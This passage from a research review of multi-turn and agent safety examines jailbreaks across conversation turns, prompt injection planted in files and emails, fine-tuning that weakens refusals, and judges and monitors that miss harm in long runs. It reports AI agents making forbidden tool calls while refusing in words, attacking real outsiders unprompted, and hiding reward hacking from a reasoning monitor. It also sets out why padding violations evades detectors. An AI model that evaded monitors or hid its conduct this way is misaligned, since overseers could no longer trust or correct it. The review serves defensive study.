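| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's context limit |

The figure for Grok 4 Fast is a range because the paper is inconsistent about the final rate. The abstract gives about 10%, while the results section reports that the rate halved, which would put it at about 40%.

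Length alone doesn't seem to weaken refusals, since Grok 4 Fast refused less often with padding and GPT-4.1-nano refused more often. The results also don't show that the models became more or less dangerous, because the padding made them worse at harmless tasks too. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it capable of helping with harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals.

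Padding placed after the task harmed performance more than padding placed before it. A chat is closer to the milder condition, since the latest request usually comes at the end. An agent's instructions may be hundreds of thousands of tokens back on a long run, which puts it in the harsher condition. OpenAI's long-horizon model had a problem of this kind when it published results after being told to keep them internal.

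GPT-4.1-nano's refusals began to change only after more than 10,000 tokens of padding, so length is a plausible cause of failures in very long sessions but doesn't explain attacks that work within a few turns. Developers could prepare models for long contexts with little effort by placing existing harmful requests inside long documents, though they would also need to check that the models can still do harmless tasks there. This evidence comes from a study that used only four models and the easiest version of the tasks, and the companies that served the models may have added their own safety filters.

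### Whether the harmful aims match

Ideally, researchers would measure the effect of gradual disclosure by comparing a direct request with a conversation that has exactly the same aim. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. Its benchmark contains 10,389 attack conversations of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful aims.

The main comparison used single-message attacks generated for the same aims as the conversations. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. But the two kinds of attack were selected differently. A newly generated conversation entered the benchmark only if it succeeded in at least 75% of trials across several models and judges, while the single messages came from a separate attack generator. The conversations would naturally look effective because they were chosen for succeeding.

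For some kinds of harm, six-turn conversations had a success rate up to 44.8 points higher than single messages. This is the benchmark's most striking number, but it is weaker evidence because the comparison matches only the category of harm, not the individual aims. It also covers only the five categories where single messages succeeded least often, so some of the gain could come from picking categories with unusually low starting rates.

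A smaller experiment in the appendix avoids the selection problem. Song and colleagues used their trained attack generators to turn 50 harmful requests that weren't in the benchmark into conversations.

| Target model | Single message | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

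Conversations still did better, but only by 3 to 13 points. With 50 single messages, the sampling error is 4 or 5 points, so the advantage is clear only for Llama. Going beyond six turns didn't consistently help, perhaps because the longer conversations strayed further from the original aim. These attacks also used messages written in advance, whereas a real attacker can respond to what the model says.

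Even this comparison favors conversations, because they were written by models trained to attack, while the single messages were ordinary requests from an existing dataset. Part of the conversations' advantage could come from better wording. The success rates are also uncertain because judges disagree. On the full benchmark, one judge put the success rate against the DeepSeek model at 83.3% and another put it at 26.6%, a difference much larger than any in the table.

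*MultiBreak* is therefore good evidence that safety training leaves gaps that attackers can exploit through conversation. It doesn't establish how much gradual disclosure adds to an attack's success when the aim, the attacker's skill and the selection of attacks are held constant.

### When the model has already given ground

A model's earlier replies could make a harmful continuation seem consistent with what came before. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by blocking the final answer's access to those replies while leaving the user's messages in place. In some of the five conversations, the classifiers then labeled more of the final answer as harmful. In others the change was much smaller, which suggests that the user's messages mattered more than the model's replies in those conversations.

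*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* adds that, when the last question stayed the same, inserting a refusal into the history or shuffling its earlier parts made the model less likely to comply. So the order of the history matters as well as its content. The finding fits the single-message result, because Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the history in its original order.

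Some models fail even though they recognize the harm. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) describes cases in which a model correctly identifies a safety violation in its written reasoning and concludes that it should refuse, but still provides the harmful content in its visible reply. The model can then keep repeating that content for the rest of the conversation. More training in detecting hidden aims wouldn't fix this, because the model has already detected the aim. The model would need training examples of correcting itself after a bad reply.

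Salmani and Lewis's results also fit this explanation. The aim was explicit from the start, and safety began to fall around the second reply, when the context was still short. Repeated pressure and the earlier replies are therefore the most likely causes, although the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

If earlier replies matter, developers may not need the model being trained to write every conversation history. In the single-message test, the models responded to their own words in much the same way when those words appeared in a user's message. This fits the August 2026 TRACE method's success with histories that other models wrote. On-policy data would still help developers find out which concessions a particular model tends to make.

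The comparison of single-turn and multi-turn data in *SaFeR-Steer* can't separate the four causes, because the conversations contained all of them. A more informative experiment would start with one set of attack conversations, each ending in a good refusal, and make several versions of it:

- the original conversations
- the same text as a single user message
- the final request after harmless filler of the same length
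- the conversations with every earlier concession replaced by a refusal

A developer could train one copy of a model on each version and test all the copies against the same new attacks. If the single-message version protected as well as the original, the turn format would be unnecessary. If the last version did much worse than the original, the concessions would be an important part of the training data.

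### Long conversations in ChatGPT

Safeguards also fail in long conversations outside experiments. In August 2025, after people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

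In that example the user discloses the risk early, so gradual disclosure isn't the problem. The model responds well at first and gets worse later. This could result from the length of the conversation, repeated requests or the model's own earlier replies, but OpenAI didn't say which.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company based these conversations on real situations and chose them because models were more likely to fail in them.

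OpenAI's next major update dealt more directly with the meaning of earlier messages by training ChatGPT to use warning signs in them when responding to a request that would look ordinary on its own. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes this training, which covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

OpenAI also extended this work to risks that build up across separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a serious concern comes up later. The notes keep the relevant content but not the original turns or most of the tokens. If they work, that is some evidence that content matters most, but OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes, so we can't separate the effect of the notes from that of the training.

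In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. In tests across conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes.

OpenAI published no absolute rates for these tests. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%, and the first case would leave four times as many unsafe responses. If the figure is a relative increase in safe responses, the earlier rate can't have been above 67%. That is far below the 95% reported in October, so the May tests were probably harder or used a different measure of success.

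## Whether chat safety training carries over to tool use

People can ignore a harmful reply, but a tool call can immediately delete a file or send money. So it matters whether a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in chat will also avoid harmful actions when it has tools. Anthropic thinks Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent largely because its safety training was mostly chat without tools, but other studies of agents often report different failures as one.

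Suppose an agent can read files and send email. It could fail in any of these ways:

- A user asks it to send someone threats, and it does.
- A user asks for a summary of the inbox, one email contains an instruction to forward the user's passwords, and the agent obeys it.
- A user asks for a routine report, and the agent decides on its own to leak a confidential file.

Chat refusal training teaches the right response to the request for threats. It may not help much with the planted instruction, because the agent should ignore that instruction and still finish the summary. In the leak case, nobody has asked for anything harmful, so the agent would have to object to its own plan. A high failure rate on planted instructions or on misconduct the agent starts itself therefore doesn't show that refusals learned in chat failed to carry over.

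### The first evidence, from 2024

BrowserART is a set of 100 tasks that tests whether an agent controlling a web browser carries out a user's harmful requests. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100 after people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. This comparison is closer to a direct test of transfer than most later work, because the harmful aims are the same in both settings. However, the rewording may account for some of the 98, and an agent that attempts a task doesn't always complete it.

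AgentHarm, also from 2024, measures the same kind of failure in agents with other tools. It found leading models "surprisingly compliant" with harmful tasks. It also reports that agents sometimes refused only after using several tools. Because it scores refusals and completed harm separately, the scores can't show how often this happens. If an agent refuses in 40% of runs and does harm in 50%, both could occur in anywhere from none of the runs to 40% of them.

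### Refusing in words while making the call

To measure that overlap, Cartagena and Teixeira built the GAP benchmark, which also concerns harmful requests from users. They placed six models in six kinds of workplace, including drug companies, schools and law firms, and gave them mock tools that returned invented personal data. Each setting had seven harmful requests. Five used known techniques for getting past refusals, and two were plain. The researchers used fixed rules to decide whether each tool call was forbidden, so the main safety score didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

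The researchers ran every request under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool, and one that encouraged it to call tools freely. They also varied the wording and the monitoring, repeated each run three times, and added legitimate requests as controls. This produced 17,420 usable results.

A run counts as a GAP case if the model makes a forbidden call but its final reply refuses the request and reveals no personal data. The table gives the share of harmful-request runs with a forbidden call, then the share that were GAP cases.

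| Model | Forbidden call, neutral prompt | Forbidden call, safety prompt | GAP, neutral prompt | GAP, safety prompt | GAP, tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

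GPT-5.2 had the largest mismatch. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, it refused in text in 266 runs but also made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). With the safety prompt, the six models together produced 219 GAP cases, about 5% of runs.

Cartagena and Teixeira's data support a narrower claim than their conclusion that text safety does not transfer to tool calls. Most forbidden calls came without any refusal. With the neutral prompt, for example, GLM-4.7 made a forbidden call in 77% of runs, but it refused in text while making the call in only 7%. The benchmark has no version without tools, so we don't know whether the models would have refused these requests in an ordinary chat, and therefore whether there was any refusal to carry over.

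The text score covers only the final reply, so a model could look up records, realize that it shouldn't share them, and then refuse. The researchers think exploration is a poor explanation for the results because 167 of the 219 cases involved just one forbidden call. But a model that looked up records once and then refused would also make just one forbidden call.

The researchers attribute Claude's lower rate of forbidden calls mainly to its avoiding tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs where a model did use a tool, each of the six models made a forbidden call 76% to 89% of the time. But most of the available calls were forbidden, so making none was usually the right response to a harmful request. Avoiding tools is a weakness only if the model also avoids them when the request is legitimate.

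The researchers suggest that models choose words and tool calls through partly separate internal processes, and that safety training has mostly changed the words. The safety prompt, a few sentences of instructions, cut GPT-5.2's forbidden calls from 69% of runs to 27%, which suggests that the separation is far from complete.

One of Claude's failures doesn't fit the explanation well either. The model's reasoning identified an attempt to manipulate it and ruled out helping to bypass security. The model then requested four secret credentials, assuming that the system's access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls did block the requests in this run, but the same calls would have succeeded in a run without them. The forbidden calls followed from a bad argument in the model's reasoning, rather than happening despite that reasoning. A rough keyword search put 222 of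 Claude's 254 failures in this category.

In a July 2026 study of a coding assistant, four models complied with about 1% of harmful requests made directly in chat and with all of them when the same aims were spread across a programming workflow.

### Instructions planted in files, emails and web pages

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in a file of working procedures, an email or a web page. In each of its 120 cases, the agent has access to a realistic workspace in software engineering, finance, healthcare, law or IT operations, and the user's requests are legitimate. The agent works through more than 40 turns of ordinary tasks before it encounters the planted instructions. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully carries out the harmful action.

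The attacks succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of the time against GPT-5.1, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 in between. Attacks placed in procedure files, which agents tend to trust most, succeeded 69% of the time on average, compared with 61% for emails and 38% for web pages.

The type of action also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, whereas GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of the relevant cases. But Claude leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to cause a leak. This suggests that a model can learn firm limits on particular actions and still fail to notice when ordinary work, such as drafting a report, helps an attacker.

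The software that connects the model to its tools also affected how often attacks succeeded. Attacks on the same Claude model succeeded 40.0% of the time in one agent framework and 48.6% in another, so a model's safety score in one product may not apply to another.

The researchers interpret these results as evidence that safety in chat differs from safety in agents. However, the main experiment has no chat baseline, and refusing the user would usually have been the wrong response. The researchers also refined the planted material by testing it on leading models, so the success rates are those of refined attacks. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether chat refusals transfer to tool use, though they are good evidence that these agents were vulnerable.

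### Fine-tuning on harmless agent tasks

Even if refusals carry over from chat to tool use, later training could weaken them. Developers often fine-tune a chat model on successful agent runs, which may contain no harmful requests. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how this fine-tuning affects a model's response to harmful requests.

They fine-tuned three open-weight models on harmless web tasks and, separately, on harmless coding tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

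| Setting | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, before | 2.42% | 23.81% | 31.75% |
| Web, after | 22.42% | 61.90% | 7.94% |
| Code, before | 71.77% | 43.38% | 15.17% |
| Code, after | 71.77% | 66.06% | 2.60% |

The web result looks more dramatic, but much of it could come from the model getting better at using websites. Before fine-tuning, it could barely use one, so it would have failed at many harmful tasks even if it was willing to try them. Of the 63 harmful tasks in the web test, the model didn't refuse 43 before fine-tuning and 58 afterward. Assuming it never completed a task that it refused, it completed 15 of those 43 and 39 of those 58. Results for the other two models also suggest a gain in skill. Their refusals of harmful web tasks rose slightly, yet their completions of such tasks doubled or quadrupled.

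The code comparison is stronger because the score on harmless tasks stayed at 71.77% while harmful completions rose by almost 23 points. If the model had not become more capable, the increase must come from a greater willingness to do harm. Refusals of harmful code tasks also fell in all five models tested this way, including two closed models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's refusal rate fell from 20% to 3%, though GPT-4o mini's fell only from 40% to 37%.

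But this comparison doesn't fully separate skill from willingness. The harmless test asks the model to write code that controls a character in a simulated household, while the harmful tasks involve things such as system files and networks. Fine-tuning could have made the model better at the harmful tasks without improving its household score. The paper also contains an unexplained discrepancy. A later table lists what seems to be the same fine-tuned Llama model with a household score of 84.3% and a harmful web completion rate of 76.2%. If 84.3% is right, ability did rise, and the code comparison loses much of its advantage over the web one.

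Even before fine-tuning, Llama refused only about a third of harmful web tasks, although it had already been through safety training. This rate doesn't cleanly measure how well its chat safety training transferred, because the web agent's standing instructions were to try not to reject the user's demands. Those instructions were the same before and after fine-tuning, so they don't explain the later drop in refusals.

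Fine-tuning may have changed how the model starts its replies more than what it recognizes as harmful. Before fine-tuning, every refusal on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Successful agent runs begin with actions, and training on them made the model much more likely to begin that way. When Hahm and colleagues forced the fine-tuned model to begin with "I can't", it completed none of the harmful web tasks, but its success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. An automatic search then found openings that raised refusals of harmful web tasks by an average of 68 percentage points across models, with little loss of success on harmless ones. This suggests the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful tasks from harmless ones, at least when given openings that made refusal easy.

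### Safety training that persisted

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety could last through further training, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that carry a hidden risk, so the failure they measure doesn't clearly belong to any of the three kinds.

One task asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the correct dose.

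Plaut trained four open-weight models by preference tuning on complete agent runs, first favoring safer runs and then more helpful ones. He measured how much of the safety gain remained with

$$\frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

where $S_{\text{safe}}$ and $S_{\text{help}}$ are the safety scores after only one kind of training, and $S_{\text{both}}$ is the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, if safety training alone gives a score of 2.5 out of 3, helpfulness training alone gives 1.5, and both in sequence give 2.34, then 84% of the gain has persisted. The actual average was also 84%.

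Gains in helpfulness, by contrast, almost disappeared when safety training came second. Across all versions, safer models tended to be less helpful, although the training data included runs that did well on both. None of the trained models learned to reliably look up the missing information and then act safely on it. Plaut also acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which would make it a weak test of whether the effects of safety training last.

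These results are compatible with Hahm and colleagues' findings. In Hahm's experiments, the models' original refusals came from their developers' safety training, and fine-tuning taught the models to imitate successful runs. Plaut's models learned safety from agent runs similar to the ones they would later train on for helpfulness. Safety learned on agent runs might be more durable than safety learned in chat, but the two studies also differ in their training methods and definitions of unsafe behavior. A better test would be to fine-tune Plaut's safety-trained agents as Hahm did and then give them harmful requests.

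Plaut's starting models provide more direct evidence because all four had already been through safety training. They scored only 1.39 to 1.74 out of 3 for safety with one of his two judges. They and 15 other open-weight models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore not teach it to ask questions before carrying out reasonable ones.

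### Removing the harmful actions from agent data

A developer who trains on agent runs could try to prevent misconduct by deleting the bad steps. Dixit (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated about 1,000 runs in which an agent sometimes took harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission, and then removed those actions to make a second dataset. A third dataset contained runs that were harmless from the start.

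The main test measured misconduct that a model starts itself, specifically whether it would leak confidential information in a fictional workplace.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Runs with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same runs with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Runs harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit suggests that instructing the generating model to include misconduct left traces throughout each run, perhaps in the order of the calls or the choice of tools. If so, every step in the filtered data could pass an individual check while those traces remain.

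But training on runs that were harmless from the start also produced more than half of the increase. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the harmless runs instead, the leak rate was 11.0%. So part of the effect came from which model wrote the runs, or from fine-tuning on generated tool calls in general. The gap of about 9 points between the filtered and originally harmless runs is the evidence for hidden traces, but those datasets also differ in the steps they contain. Dixit tested only one model, with a single prompt for each scenario. Blackmail stayed below 3%, and separate tests for scheming found none, so the training doesn't seem to have made the model misbehave everywhere.

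### Misbehavior tied to a familiar format

Chat tests might miss bad behavior that appears only in settings like those in a model's training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed how this can happen in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chats, then asking it general questions such as how to make money quickly.

After training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chats, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary prompts less than 0.4% of the time, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. When the system prompt required answers to look like Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. The harmless chats had taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation but didn't remove what it had learned from the insecure code.

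These tests use chat questions with unusual formatting, so they don't measure tool use directly. But an agent's input is full of code, tool descriptions and structured data. If a model has learned bad behavior from examples in those formats, good behavior in ordinary chat may be weak evidence of how it behaves as an agent.

In the same study, chat training did carry over to a different format when it came after the bad examples. When the researchers trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats, the rate of misaligned answers to the code-like prompts fell to 0.41%. This was far below the rates for the mixtures, though still about ten times the rate for ordinary prompts.

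### Calling an attack harmful and still carrying it out

A model can also know that an action is harmful and take it anyway. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models also had access to the real internet. AISI (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

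The exercise didn't call for attacks on outsiders, so the model started this misconduct itself. Across 122 runs with several models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs. The test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses for its generally available models, so the rate doesn't describe an ordinary product.

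*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

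The direct question may have focused the model on the harm, while in the exercise it was focused on retrieving the data. The difference could therefore come from pursuing a goal rather than from having tools. Either way, single-reply examples that ask whether such an attack is harmful would mostly teach Mythos 5 an answer it already gives. Training probably has to cover the point in the task where the model rationalizes going ahead.

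## Whether judges can score whole conversations and agent runs

Training can correct a bad step deep inside an agent run only if a judge detects it. The judge can be a reward model, a general-purpose language model with written instructions, or a set of automatic checks. When training uses one score for the whole run, a mistake by the judge affects every step.

If the judge misses one harmful action in a 64-step run that scores above average, training reinforces that action along with the other 63 steps. A false alarm on a harmless run can discourage all 64 steps. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many runs, but systematic ones don't. If a judge usually misses harm late in a long run, training will keep reinforcing it.

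Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes the incentive this creates. An agent earns reward for completing its task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. In the simplest case, a violation adds $g$ to the task reward, the penalty is $c$, and the monitor catches a share $p$ of violations. Breaking the rule then pays on average if

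$$g > p\,c$$

With $g = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, violations raise the agent's expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than half of them. Baum adds that more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, so $p$ may fall during training.

### Choosing the better of two runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested how well judges compare complete agent runs. Their benchmark contains 1,171 pairs of runs, each pair with the same task and tools. The judge has to pick the better run, so guessing would be right half the time. The tasks cover planning, recovering from errors, recognizing when the available tools don't help, and refusing harmful requests.

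To build the pairs, the researchers had several models attempt each task. About 70% of the runs in the benchmark came directly from these attempts. The rest contain deliberate flaws, added either by fixed rules or by a model that edited the agent's visible text but not its tool calls. A panel of other models scored each run from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring runs with lower-scoring ones. They kept a pair only if the higher-scoring run also won a separate comparison.

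In one safety example, an agent spends a long conversation helping a hospital team fix its software. The user then asks for a script that would disable a badge check on the hospital's tablets. The judge has to recognize that the agent should refuse this request, even though it was right to help with the earlier ones.

| Kind of judge | Number tested | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
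| Reward models that score each run separately | 6 | 53–69% | 49–59% |
| Reward models that compare two runs and write a critique | 3 | 65–66% | 57–62% |
| General language models that compare two runs | 12 | 51–70% | 41–85% |

No judge averaged more than 70% over all the tasks. GPT-5 was the best judge on safety, at 84.8%, while the reward models that score runs separately were barely better than guessing. Those reward models are the easiest kind to use in reinforcement learning, because they turn each run directly into a number.

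The safety results are rough because they come from only 51 pairs and have a sampling error of 5 to 7 points. Length may also have affected them. The better run in these pairs averages 1,219 tokens and the worse one 2,233, perhaps because refusals tend to end runs early. A judge biased toward longer runs would do badly here even if it could recognize unsafe behavior. GPT-5 may also have had a small advantage, since the newer GPT-5.1 helped label the pairs.

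The judges' mistakes were systematic, which is a bigger problem for training than how many they made. Wang and colleagues found that judges often excused a violation at the end of a run if many helpful turns came before it. Judges also preferred agents that said they lacked the right tool to agents that refused on principle, and they rewarded unnecessary tool calls. A policy trained on such scores could learn to blame missing tools instead of refusing, or to make calls it doesn't need.

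A flawed judge can still be useful for choosing among finished attempts. In a separate test of tool use, the judge with the best overall accuracy picked one of four attempts at each task. Its choices scored 55.1%, compared with 49.3% for random choices and 61.5% for perfect ones, so it captured about half of the possible gain. But reinforcement learning uses the judge thousands of times rather than once, and the policy can adapt to its mistakes.

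### Accuracy on longer runs

Wang and colleagues report that judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several did worse than guessing. Accuracy fell most steeply among language models that compare two runs, which the researchers attribute to having to read both at once.

But few pairs can be that long. The longest single run is just under 30,000 tokens, so an input exceeds 32,000 only when it combines two long runs. Even in the hardest group of planning tasks, runs average about 6,500 tokens.

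Sorting the same benchmark by number of turns gives a different picture.

| Turns | Language-model judges | Reward models that score runs separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The language models were more accurate on the longest runs than on the shortest. But runs of different lengths also come from different tasks, and many of the shortest ones test whether an agent recognizes when its tools are irrelevant. Neither way of sorting the pairs isolates the effect of length.

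A better test would make the same run longer without changing what is wrong with it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes closer by generating agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns for seven models acting as monitors. In one test condition, two monitors lost up to 39 points as the transcripts grew, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short transcripts didn't predict which monitors would fail, so a developer who plans to score long runs has to test the judge on them.

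### Short harmful passages in long texts

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured how text length affects guards, the classifiers that flag unsafe text. They tested 15 guards, counting two models twice because each has a strict and a loose setting. They placed a passage known to be safe or unsafe inside harmless Wikipedia text, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words.

Between the shortest and longest texts, the share of unsafe passages that the guards caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points. The share of safe passages that they wrongly flagged rose by only 1.3 points.

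This may happen because the unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of a longer text, or because the guard handles long inputs badly whatever they contain. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating the unsafe passage until it filled the required length.

| What fills the text | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text around one unsafe passage | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 points |
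| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 points |

Length without dilution lowered the score by about 18 points. The researchers attribute the other 33 points, about two-thirds of the decline, to dilution. Repeating the passage probably understates the effect of length, because a guard that handles the middle of a long text poorly could still detect a copy at the beginning but would miss a single passage in the middle.

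Detection also fell with filler other than Wikipedia text. In a smaller test with six guards, it fell by 41 points when the filler came from real chats and by 35 points when it was computer code. Guards could therefore also miss harm in long conversations and coding runs.

In the earlier example, violations benefit the agent if the monitor catches fewer than half of them, so a detection rate of 76% removes the incentive and a rate of 25% leaves it in place. An agent can also partly control the length of its runs. If violations are harder to find in long runs, training could favor agents that surround violations with unnecessary work, although the *LongGuard* experiments didn't involve training an agent.

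One remedy is to cut the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each piece separately, and flag the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. The worst-turn part of the reward in *SaFeR-Steer* uses the same logic. With piece sizes chosen for each guard and text length, the method raised the average score of six guards from 64.9 to 82.0. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed harm and false alarms.

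Cutting a conversation or agent run into pieces has two drawbacks. The guard can't catch a harmful task that an attacker has split into harmless-looking parts, because no piece contains the whole task. Checking many pieces also makes false alarms more likely. A text of 32,768 words has 64 pieces of 512 words, so if the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag 47% of harmless texts of that length. The main test may understate this problem, because the researchers had removed any filler that a set of guards flagged as unsafe.

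### Judges that reason before scoring

These results may not apply to reward models that reason before they give a score. Many guards give a verdict right after reading the text, so a single decision has to reflect all of it. A judge that reasons can go through a run step by step, write down the suspicious action, and base its score on those notes. The harmful step would be a large part of the notes even if it was a tiny part of the run.

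Reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem, however. Three of the guards in *LongGuard* are designed to reason, and their results were very different.

| Guard | Caught at 256 words | Caught at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 44.5% |
| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2% | 14.6% |

The largest of the three guards did best, but they also differ in their training, so we can't tell how much either size or reasoning helped.

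The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which allows a closer comparison. The version built to reason at length judged 78.9% of the safety pairs correctly, compared with 65.7% for the ordinary version. But the reasoning version did worse on three of the four groups of planning tasks, and its overall average was about a point lower. Longer reasoning may help a judge more with safety than with other aspects of a run, although 51 short pairs are not enough to establish this.

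### Training on what a model writes in its reasoning

Judges can also read the reasoning of the agent they are grading. In *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, a second model acted as a monitor and read o3-mini's written reasoning on programming tasks. This could catch reward hacking far more effectively than watching only the agent's actions and outputs. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward also produced more capable and better-aligned agents, as long as training didn't optimize against the monitor very much.

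Scoring a wider span gives the judge more evidence, but it also puts training pressure on more of what the model writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put this pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

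If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The model was hiding more of its reward hacking without doing less of it. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on its reasoning probably caused it to mention them less often. The comparison doesn't establish that this pressure also caused the increase in hacking. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

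The same thing could happen when a judge scores whole runs. For example, MOSAIC's judge reads the agent's reasoning, and the judge's score affects every output in the run, including that reasoning. An agent could improve its score by planning fewer harmful actions or by no longer writing such plans down. Developers can avoid rewarding the agent for leaving plans out of its reasoning if they use the reasoning only for monitoring and not for the reward, but the judge then has less evidence.

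### The cost of labeling replies, steps and runs

The unit of labeling affects how much a judge has to read and how much harm a wrong label can do. The figures below assume about 500 tokens for a single answer and 131,000 for a typical 64-step programming run, the lengths Zhang gives in *From Reasoning to Agentic*.

| What the judge labels | Tokens to read | Outputs affected by one wrong label | Error to expect |
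|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | About 500, plus the prompt | 1 | Missing a harmful aim that earlier messages would reveal |
| Every step in a run, with its history | About 4.3 million | 1 | Approving a step whose danger appears only later |
| A whole run | 131,000 | 64 | Missing one harmful step among many harmless ones |
| The better of two runs | 262,000 | 128 | Losing track of details in a very long input |

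Labeling every step takes so much work because the judge has to reread the early part of the run for each later step. Software can reduce the rereading by storing its work on the part the steps share, and a person could label all the steps in one reading. MONA's overseer also has to make a separate judgment at every step.

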